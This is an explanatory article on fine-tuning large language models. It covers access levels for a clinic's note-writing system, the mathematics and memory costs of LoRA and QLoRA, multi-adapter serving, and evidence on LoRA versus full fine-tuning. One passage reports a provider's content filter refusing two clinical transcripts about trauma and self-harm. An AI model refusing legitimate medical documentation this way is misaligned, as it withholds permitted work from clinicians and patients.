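# Who fine-tunes large language models, and how low-rank adaptation and hosted fine-tuning services affect the case for changing a model's weights

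## Ways to adapt a language model, and the access each one needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Models in use today have from about a billion to more than a trillion weights. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The usual aim is to make the model do one job more reliably, or in a more particular style, than the version its developer released.

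Anyone considering fine-tuning faces two separate questions. The first is whether the model's weights must change or better instructions would be enough. The second is whether users must hold the weights on machines they control or can leave them with a company that runs the model as a service. Researchers, companies, public institutions and individuals all fine-tune models, and a group can have a strong reason to change the weights but no reason to hold them, or the reverse.

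Suppose a medical clinic records and transcribes the conversation at each visit, and wants a model to draft the doctor's note in the clinic's own format. These notes often have four headings: what the patient reports, what the examination found, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. Several teams have built such a system, using quite different methods.

### How training changes the weights

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts from random weights and adjusts them over a vast body of text so that the tokens that really do come next become more probable. Formally, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make this loss small:

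$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Only a few organizations have the computing power and data for this training, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions before releasing it. The clinic would start from a released model, called the base model. This could be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download subject to its licence, or a closed model, which customers can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

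Further training costs far less than pretraining, but it can still require a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, needs about 16 GB of graphics-processor memory per billion weights, by a common rule of thumb. Li and colleagues use that rule to calculate that a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on file called an adapter, needs much less.

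Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, tried three kinds of further training on the clinic's problem. They used the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Physicians on the team first agreed on a note format, because the notes in the public dataset varied so much in style and quality that a model trained to copy them would have had no single target.

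Continued pretraining came first. It applies the pretraining loss to a large amount of unlabelled text, often to add a language or a field of knowledge. The team used up to 1.2 billion tokens of hospital discharge summaries. Afterwards the model wrote in the style of a discharge summary, but followed instructions less well and made up more details.

The next step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Here each input was a visit transcript and each output was a reference note for that visit. The loss is the same as before, except that only the note's tokens count towards it. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a closed model, wrote the reference notes from a prompt describing the physicians' format.

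Reinforcement learning works from scores given to the model's own outputs: the model drafts, a person or another program judges the drafts, and training makes the better-judged kind more probable. Wang and colleagues used a simplified form, direct preference optimization, which needs only pairs of notes, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), for the same transcript $x$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

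where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that the team chooses. The loss falls as the preferred note gains probability relative to the rejected one. At first the model's own drafts served as the rejected notes, with Gemini as the teacher. Later, physicians judged the model's drafts themselves.

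Training improved the scores less than the gains from step to step suggest. The team measured word overlap with the reference notes on a scale from 0 to 1. For the assessment and plan, the version they carried forward scored 0.12 after continued pretraining, 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.52 after the first stage of reinforcement learning. But the unmodified chat version of Llama 2, given only a prompt, had scored 0.45. Most of the later gain recovered what continued pretraining had lost, and versions that skipped that step finished at about 0.49. Because Gemini wrote the reference notes, a note can also score higher by sounding like Gemini without being a better note.

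### Prompting, retrieval and quantization

Prompting changes the text a model receives and leaves its weights unchanged. The clinic could describe its format, paste in a few example notes and add the new transcript. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Included Health, an American telehealth company. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the visit. OpenAI's GPT-4o then uses several worked examples to write three sections of the note in parallel, and a second prompt checks each section, for a total of six model calls per note. The company's contract with OpenAI covers the privacy of patient data. Clinicians must review every note. For the section on the patient's present illness, the drafts were on average only 4% longer than the versions clinicians submitted.

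Retrieval also works through the prompt. A separate search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt when the model is used. For the clinic, these might be the patient's earlier notes or an insurer's current list of covered drugs. Such facts differ between patients or change from month to month, so training them into the weights would make little sense.

The team at Included Health eventually fine-tuned BART, a small, older open-weight model, rather than GPT-4o. They used a single Apple chip and about 130,000 training pairs, each made up of a generated note and the clinician's edited version. They couldn't train on the visits themselves because the company doesn't keep transcripts. The tuned model shortened the present-illness section by 17%, which was too much. The result was shorter than what clinicians submitted and a little further from it in meaning, and it left out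 some statements that a symptom was absent, which doctors record on purpose.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. It changes the weights but does not train the model. A 13-billion-weight model takes up about 26 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 6.5 GB at 4 bits, which could determine whether it fits on a computer the clinic already owns. Rounding the weights can make the model perform worse, and *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) cites experiments in which extreme compression significantly hurt the performance of Llama 3 models. Quantizing a model also requires having its weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do it.

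### Four levels of access

Which of these methods the clinic can use depends on the access the provider gives it. Four levels of access are enough to determine who ends up with the tuned model, though *Structured Access for Third Party Research* distinguishes finer ones, such as seeing the probabilities behind an output and fine-tuning with a custom loss.

| Level of access | The user can change | The user can see | The user can keep | The user can move elsewhere |
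|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Instructions, examples, retrieved documents, a few settings | Outputs, sometimes their probabilities | Prompts and outputs | Prompts, after retesting them on the new model |
| Hosted tuning of a closed model | The weights, indirectly, through uploaded examples and a handful of settings | Outputs and a few training measurements | The training examples | The training examples, but not the tuned model |
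| Hosted tuning of an open-weight model, with a downloadable result | The weights, with more settings and on some services the training code | Training measurements and the resulting weights | The tuned weights or the adapter | The tuned model, within its licence |
| Weights on one's own machines | Anything that the licence and the hardware allow | Every weight and every internal calculation | The base model and every version made from it | All of it |

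With **prompting only**, the clinic needs no training data or hardware, but the provider decides when to retire the model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027 and the Whisper model in its API on February 26. Included Health's scribe used both models when Morse and colleagues described it. A clinic in that position can keep its prompts but has to check that they still produce acceptable notes on a replacement model.

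**Hosted tuning of a closed model.** In Google's service for its Gemini models, for example, the customer uploads a file of example inputs and ideal outputs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer may also set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. The service then provides an address on Google's cloud to which the clinic can send transcripts. According to the platform's technical reference, Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, customers can name a storage folder for the tuning output only when the model is open. Similarly, a training job for one of Amazon's closed Nova models writes the tuned version to a storage area that AWS manages.

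Miller and colleagues found that in June 2025 OpenAI's tuning service let customers adjust three numerical settings and watch three measurements during training, but not examine the weights before or after. OpenAI is now closing self-service tuning and will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027. It shuts down each tuned model together with its base model, so a clinic that had tuned GPT-4o mini would lose its version on January 14. The clinic would still have its training examples, which are probably the most valuable thing it made, and could use them to train a different model.

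**Hosted tuning of an open-weight model.** The provider still supplies the hardware, but the customer can take the tuned weights and run them elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists models that include MedGemma, Google's open-weight model for medicine. When a job finishes, Google saves the tuned weights to the customer's own cloud storage, from which the customer can export them. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives the customer more control. The customer writes the loss function and the training loop on an ordinary computer, and the company runs the calculations on its graphics processors. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* describes an archive containing the adapter and its configuration, so the clinic would also need a copy of the base model to use the adapter.

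A customer can't always tell from a provider's list of models whether it can download the tuned model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the closed Claude 3 Haiku and several open-weight Llama models in one table, so a clinic would have to check separately whether it could download a tuned Llama. Even if it could, the training examples would still pass through the provider's machines, so patient data would leave the clinic unless it trained on invented visits and kept real ones for later use on site.

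**Weights on one's own machines.** The clinic can now do everything in the table, including continued pretraining and quantization, and no provider can withdraw the model. The clinic also has to provide the hardware and the upkeep. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 3, a Google open-weight model with 4 billion weights, with an adapter for visit notes, on one Apple computer with 64 GB of memory. They compared it with GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, on 250 synthetic visits. Automatic checks accepted or rejected each note after up to three rounds of drafting. The local model's notes passed in 75.2% of visits and GPT-4.1's in 98.4%. When the team sent only the local model's 62 rejected cases to GPT-4.1, the combination passed in 249 of the 250 visits.

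Quality was therefore not the reason to prefer the local model. Fatehi and colleagues give three others. First, the provider's content filter refused two transcripts about trauma and self-harm, and the local model wrote acceptable notes for both. Second, most visits need no outside company to write the note. Third, a provider can change or retire its model, while a local copy stays as it is. OpenAI, for example, will retire GPT-4.1 on the same January day as GPT-4o.

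### Changing the weights and holding them

Every combination of answers to the two questions makes sense for the clinic under some circumstances. Included Health neither changed nor held the weights of the model that writes its notes; a capable closed model, good prompts and a privacy contract were enough. A clinic with the same contract whose doctors keep making the same corrections might tune a closed model on those corrections, changing weights it never holds. A clinic that isn't allowed to send transcripts outside the building could download an open-weight model and prompt it there, holding the weights without changing them. An untouched Llama 2 scored 0.45, which suggests this approach was partly workable even with a weak model, and current open-weight models are far stronger.

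Wang and colleagues did both, and their results show how one choice can force the other. Three physicians rated notes from the tuned Llama, Gemini and human doctors without knowing which was which, and found the tuned model's notes acceptable or better on every criterion in 90.4% of ratings. Gemini still had the highest average on all three criteria, though the team doubts that the small differences matter in practice. A prompt was therefore enough to get notes in the physicians' format. But the team wanted a model that was cheap to run behind the hospital's firewall, which meant a small one that needed training to come close to Gemini. Fatehi and colleagues also compared a tuned small model with a large closed one, so their study is better evidence about the drawbacks of holding the weights than about the benefit of changing them.

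A clinic can hold the weights of one model and still send patient data to another company. The automatic checks in that system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, so every transcript was sent off site for checking, even when the note was written on site. To keep the whole process on its own machines, a clinic has to run the checks there too or rely on its doctors to do them. *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost* (2025) describes a smaller model for local note-writing, fine-tuned and with 1 billion weights, that runs entirely on the user's device.

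## How low-rank adaptation works and what it saves

Fatehi and colleagues' local note-writer was Gemma 3 with a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) to solve a storage problem. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and full fine-tuning for each new task produced another 175 billion to store and run. Earlier research had suggested that a pretrained model could learn a new task even if training adjusted it in only a small number of ways. Hu and colleagues therefore guessed that the change to the weights was much simpler than the weights themselves and would fit in far fewer numbers. How far that guess holds depends on the task and the amount of training data.

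### The formula

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers, arranged in a stack of layers. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns a list of $k$ numbers, $x$, into a list of $d$ numbers, $Wx$. Full fine-tuning may change all $d \times k$ entries of $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

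$A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. Their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so it can be added to $W$. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 32. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, which is 128 times fewer.

This compression limits what the correction can do. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present. For each pattern, $B$ holds a direction in which to push the output. A rank-16 adapter can make 16 such adjustments to a matrix, while full fine-tuning could make up to 4,096.

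The person running the training chooses the constant $\alpha$ in advance. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses 32, a common choice, so at rank 16 the correction is multiplied by 2. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, one per pattern, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. The expected size of the first update is then the same at any rank, and a learning rate that works at one rank works about as well at another.

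Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. The reason for setting only one of the two to zero is in the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If $G$ is the gradient for $W'$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

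While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero, so the first training step changes only $B$. Both can change from the second step on. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither would ever change. If both started with random values, the model would begin with noise added to every adapted matrix.

After that, training runs as it does in ordinary fine-tuning, with the same loss functions. The model processes some examples, and the software computes the loss and passes gradients back through every layer. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, then changes $A$ and $B$ while $W$ stays frozen.

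### The size of an adapter

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. Four are in the attention part, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For each matrix, an adapter needs $r$ weights per input and $r$ weights per output.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter weights per unit of rank |
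|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Attention: key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward: up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward: down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| **One layer** | | | **81,920** |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 2.6 million weights at rank 1 and 42 million at rank 16, the latter about half a percent of the model's weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the rank-16 adapter takes up about 84 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. Thinking Machines Lab gives slightly higher counts for the same model, about 3 million at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. The figures agree if its adapters also cover the matrix that turns the last layer's output into token probabilities. A rank-256 adapter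 would take up about 1.4 GB.

An adapter's size also depends on which matrices are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. For GPT-3 they used rank 4 on just the query and value matrices, which shrank the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Practitioners now usually adapt the feed-forward matrices as well, because several teams got better results that way. In Llama-3.1-8B those matrices account for about two thirds of the adapter.

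### Memory during training

The rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights comes from the 16 bytes that training has to store for each weight it changes. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) counts 2 bytes for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient and 12 for AdamW, the usual optimizer. Those 12 bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradients and a running average of their squares, at 4 bytes each. Some versions of the optimizer use less memory, including one that needs 6 bytes instead of 12.

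Full fine-tuning with standard AdamW needs 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. With LoRA, the 8 billion frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, or 16 GB, because training doesn't update them. The 42 million adapter weights still need all 16 bytes each, or about 0.7 GB. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) allows twice as much for each adapter weight, which would raise the adapter's share to 1.3 GB. Either way, the total is around 17 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while full fine-tuning would not fit on a single 80 GB data-center card.

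The memory saved grows with the size of the model. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Zhu and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning needs about 1,120 GB and LoRA needs 142 GB. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about what the frozen weights alone take up.

None of these calculations includes activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. Activations take more memory as the number and length of the training examples processed at once increase. LoRA does not remove them, because gradients must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier layers. If a clinic trains on transcripts of long visits, activations could need far more memory than the adapter does.

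*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports the memory used when training adapters for a 7-billion-weight model on one example at a time. The adapter weights took up 26 MB, and the gradients passing through the adapters' inputs took up 567 MB. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, reduced the 567 MB to about 18 MB per example. A lower rank would have saved very little memory, because the adapter was already a small part of the total.

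### Training over a quantized base

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory goes to the frozen weights. These never change during training, so they don't need enough precision to record small updates. QLoRA (Dettmers et al.) quantizes them to 4 bits and trains a 16-bit adapter on top.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. A trained model's weights roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero, so QLoRA's number format places its 16 values more densely near zero. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest entry and rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of the 16 values. Storing one scale per block would add half a bit per weight, but quantizing the scales as well reduces that to about an eighth of a bit, which saves roughly 3 GB on a model with 65 billion weights.

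Before each matrix multiplication in QLoRA, the software converts these 4-bit codes back to 16-bit approximations of the original weights, which the graphics processor then uses. Gradients pass through these approximate weights to the adapter, so training fits the adapter to the same rounded model it will be used with.

This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight Llama model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional card at the time. The team trained a 33-billion-weight chatbot on a single consumer card in less than 12 hours. In theory, 4-bit storage would shrink the frozen part of Llama-3.1-8B from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB, but the actual figure is probably higher, since the quantized 7-billion-weight model took up 5 GB.

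In April 2026, Li and colleagues described LoRA as the de facto standard among methods that train only a small part of a model. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, maintains a software library called PEFT that lets users add LoRA with two extra commands. In one of its examples, this leaves 3.7 million of 3.1 billion weights trainable. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's settings with another of its libraries. The usual recipe now keeps the 2021 formula and still starts the adapters' contribution at zero, but it puts adapters on all the large matrices. People short of memory can also quantize the base model.

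### Computation during training

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Thinking Machines Lab derives the difference by counting multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) for a single token and a square matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Full fine-tuning performs three operations. Here $\bar{x}$, $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{W}$ stand for the gradients of $x$, $y$ and $W$:

1. The forward pass computes the output, $y = Wx$, in $N^2$ multiply-adds.
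2. The backward pass computes the gradient for the input, $\bar{x} = W^{\top}\bar{y}$, in another $N^2$.
3. It also computes the gradient for the weights, $\bar{W} = \bar{y}x^{\top}$, in another $N^2$.

LoRA still needs the first two, since the output depends on $W$ and earlier layers need their gradients. It skips the third because $W$ is frozen. $A$ and $B$ have $Nr$ entries each and go through all three operations, which adds $3Nr$ for each of them. The total is $2N^2 + 6Nr$ instead of $3N^2$, and the ratio between them is

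$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

For a width of 4,096 and rank 16, LoRA needs 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. At rank 256 it needs 79%, and at about rank 683 the saving disappears. These figures exclude the attention calculation between tokens, which takes the same amount of computation with either method and can be large for long texts.

Real training runs do not always achieve the full one-third saving. Hu and colleagues came fairly close with GPT-3, where throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics processor, cutting the time per token by about 25%. Zhu and colleagues timed a single layer of width 4,096. Adding a LoRA adapter should have increased the frozen layer's work by about 1%, but it made the layer about 40% slower in the forward pass and 36% slower in the backward pass.

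The delay came from moving data. An adapter's multiplications are small, but the processor has to read and write the layer's full set of activations to perform them. This raised memory traffic to 2.64 times that of the frozen layer. If each of the three operations in full fine-tuning takes about the same time, slowdowns of this size would cancel LoRA's entire saving in computation for that layer. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the software to combine several steps each time it reads the data, which made LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average. Someone renting hardware by the hour can therefore expect LoRA to need fewer or smaller processors, but it may not make training faster.

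### Merging an adapter into the weights

Software can run a model with a trained adapter by keeping the two separate, computing $Wx$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ and adding the results. Or the user can merge the adapter into the model by calculating $W'$ once for each adapted matrix and saving the result as an ordinary model.

A merged Llama-3.1-8B has the same size and shape as the original and runs at the same speed, which was one of LoRA's attractions in 2021. Older methods added small layers to the model, which slowed it down because a processor has to work through layers in order. Hu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 21% and 30% for two such designs when a version of GPT-2 handled one short request at a time. Subtracting the same correction reverses the merge and restores the base model, apart from small rounding errors.

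Only someone who has the base model's weights can merge an adapter into them. The merged model doesn't need a separate copy of the base, so a clinic could move it to another machine as a single model. But it takes up 16 GB, as much as the base, and a second merged version would take up another 16 GB.

Merging is awkward after QLoRA because adding a 16-bit correction to a 4-bit weight rarely gives one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. The user can store the merged model at 16 bits, which gives up the memory saving, or quantize it again, which adds new rounding errors. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) therefore classes QLoRA as a way to make training cheaper that does not directly produce a quantized model, and describes other methods that do.

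### Many adapters on one server

Suppose a company drafts notes for 100 clinics and trains a separate Llama-3.1-8B adapter for each clinic's format. If it merges each adapter into the base model's weights, it has 100 models to run, and most of them will be idle most of the time. Keeping the adapters separate lets the company serve every clinic from a single copy of the base model.

The benefit comes from batching, which means processing several requests together. Because a model writes one token at a time, a single request leaves most of a graphics processor's capacity unused. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened each step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, but from 17 to 34 for longer ones. Ordinary batching requires every request to use the same weights, so with 100 merged models, requests from different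 clinics could not share a batch.

Punica is a serving system that gets around this by splitting the calculation. For a request $j$ from clinic $c$, each adapted matrix produces

$$y_j = Wx_j + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_c(A_c x_j)$$

The first term uses the same $W$ for every clinic, so the processor computes it for the whole batch in one large multiplication. For the second term, the software groups the requests by adapter and runs all the groups' small multiplications at once, using a program written for the purpose. Hu and colleagues had noted that adapters could be chosen separately for each request in a batch, but mainly for uses where speed was not critical, and Punica showed that this could be done quickly.

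Chen and colleagues tested Punica on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with rank-16 adapters, one A100 graphics processor and batches of up to 32 requests. It produced about 1,044 tokens per second whether all the requests used one adapter or each used a different one. vLLM, a widely used serving program that did not yet support adapters, reached 1,140 running only the base model, so the adapters reduced throughput by roughly 8%. Across their tests, Punica achieved 12 times the throughput of systems that could batch only requests for the same adapter, and added 2 milliseconds per token. Loading a new adapter onto the processor also took about 2 milliseconds, much less than the time needed to generate one token.

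A graphics processor's memory still limits how many adapters it can hold. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) kept all the adapters in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper, and copied to the graphics processor only those used by the current batch. With rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, one A100 handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Throughput fell only slightly because the number of requests in a batch limits how many adapters it uses, regardless of how many are in main memory. When each adapter was instead merged into its own copy of the model, the A100 handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

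Sheng and colleagues also tested a server that merged one adapter at a time into the base model and switched between them. It was faster than S-LoRA with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the processor spent time switching and had fewer requests to batch. Merging therefore probably suits a clinic with one model of its own, but not a company serving many clinics.

These techniques are now part of standard serving software. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a request can name an adapter as if it were a separate model, and the server processes it alongside requests for the base model and other adapters. SGLang, another open-source serving program, draws on Punica and S-LoRA. SGLang's newer program for adapter calculations cuts delays by 20% to 80% compared with its basic one.

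A provider can share the base model during training as well. Zhu and colleagues trained several adapters at once on the same processors, filling gaps in one customer's job with work from another's. Combined with their faster layers, this made training 1.47 times as fast on average as it was on a standard system.

### Limits on sharing

Large batches run more slowly when many adapters are active. The early results suggest that adding adapters causes almost no slowdown, but they come from fairly small batches or from servers where few adapters were active at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, ran vLLM with a fixed batch of 256 requests and varied how many adapters those requests used. Going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per step from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, and from 35.7 to 80.0 for the 7-billion-weight Mistral. Each customer's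 text would appear at less than half the speed.

Part of the cause was that vLLM reserved enough processor capacity for each adapter to handle the entire batch. An adapter with 10 requests needed one block of work, but vLLM reserved 16, and the other 15 started up with nothing to do. Matching the reserved capacity more closely to the requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% when there were 128 of them.

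The LoRazor system goes further and stops using a request's adapter partway through the answer, leaving the base model to finish. Combined with the better allocation of capacity, this let it complete up to three times as many requests per second as vLLM, but accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and the loss varied a lot between tasks. If a clinic uses an adapter to keep the whole note in a particular format, dropping it after the first few words could leave the rest of the note in the wrong format.

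Customers with small adapters can also get slower responses when they share a server with customers who have large ones. The programs that process mixed batches size their work for the highest rank in the batch, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). When a rank-8 adapter shared a server with a rank-128 adapter, the slowest responses from the smaller one took 84% longer. A provider can avoid this by grouping adapters of similar rank or by capping the rank. vLLM advises operators to set the server's maximum rank no higher than the highest rank they plan to use, since a higher setting wastes memory.

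The operator also sets how many adapters can be active at once. By default, SGLang reserves space on the graphics processor for 8, counting the unmodified base model as one if anyone is using it, and requests for other adapters wait for a space. Reserving more spaces uses more memory. Loading adapters in the background can shorten the wait, but it can also break up batches. In SGLang's example, loading four adapters first and then processing their requests together takes 28 milliseconds, while starting each request as soon as its adapter loads takes up to 82.

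Adding adapters to a running server also creates a security risk. vLLM warns operators not to allow it in production except in an isolated environment they fully trust. A company that lets outside customers upload adapters would need more protection than the standard software provides.

### What 100 versions cost to store

Even with these limits, adapters save a lot of memory. For the company with 100 clinics, 100 full copies of Llama-3.1-8B would take up 1,600 GB. One shared copy and 100 rank-16 adapters would take up 16 GB plus 8.4 GB, or about 24 GB. Holding the full copies would require twenty graphics processors with 80 GB each, while the shared version fits on one, with more than half of its memory left for processing requests. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 versions of GPT-3 would need 35 TB as full copies and 354 GB with adapters.

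The saving depends on running many versions at once from the same base model. A clinic that wants a different base model, or has fully fine-tuned its own, needs a separate 16 GB copy and can't share batches with other clinics. A clinic that runs a single adapter on its own machine still stores a whole base model, and the machine sits idle whenever no doctor needs a note. LoRA makes training much cheaper for that clinic, but it can't spread the cost of running the model across many customers, as a company serving them all from one base model can.

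## When low-rank adaptation matches full fine-tuning

On current evidence, a model tuned with LoRA usually performs about as well as a fully fine-tuned one when the training set has up to tens of thousands of examples, and in much of reinforcement learning. Both results depend on choosing suitable training settings. LoRA often falls short when the goal is to teach the model a large amount of new material.

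### The case against LoRA in 2024

The early results in LoRA's favor came mostly from small models, or from tasks that are easy for a model with billions of weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested harder tasks in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and searched for the best learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of test problems that the best rank-256 adapter and the best fully fine-tuned model solved.

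| Training | Tokens of training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pretraining | up to 20 billion | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | up to 20 billion | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Programming, supervised | 73 million | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, supervised | 103 million | 0.634 | 0.642 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of code to do about as well as full fine-tuning with 4 billion. In supervised fine-tuning, rank 256 closed the gap, but the lower ranks that most people used did not always close it. On programming, rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417. Low ranks were enough on a broad mixture of chat and other tasks.

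To find out why, Biderman and colleagues measured how full fine-tuning had changed the weights during continued pretraining on code. Reproducing 90% of the variance in that change would have taken a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters typically use. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the task needs such a high rank, because a lower-rank change might work equally well. They recommended LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, at rank 256 if memory allows, but not for continued pretraining.

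### Thinking Machines Lab's experiments

In September 2025 John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, which tries to determine more generally when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The company has a commercial interest in the answer. As timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) pointed out, it sells LoRA training through Tinker, which it announced the same week.

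The team varied the rank from 1 to 512 and trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, including one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition and compared the best results. In the supervised runs, they made one pass through Tulu3, a dataset for instruction following, or through part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. The team measured loss instead of test scores, because loss gives cleaner curves and doesn't depend on the choice of test.

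At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that, they still improved, but more slowly.

This parity depended on where the adapters were placed. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with a similar number of weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-128 feed-forward adapters with 0.24 billion weights learned better than rank-256 attention adapters with 0.25 billion. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no gain. Many papers had followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices, so some of them probably underrated LoRA.

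LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The fitted ratio was 9.8 across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and it may be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. The researchers could not explain this ratio. Their attempted derivation gives the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which would be 64 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Anyone who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning is therefore likely to conclude that LoRA is worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an example, comparing the two methods on a system that classifies prompts by safety, with 15 training runs for each. The first comparison was inconclusive. After the researchers tuned the learning rates, LoRA's score rose 1.88 percentage points to 84.45%, against 84.07% for full fine-tuning. The two scores were statistically equivalent to within a point.

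Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, also mattered. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's disadvantage grew with batch size, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the penalty may matter little in practice. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) disputes the general rule that smaller batches are better for LoRA and finds settings where large batches don't hurt performance. It also attributes some of the reported advantages of newer LoRA variants to batch size.

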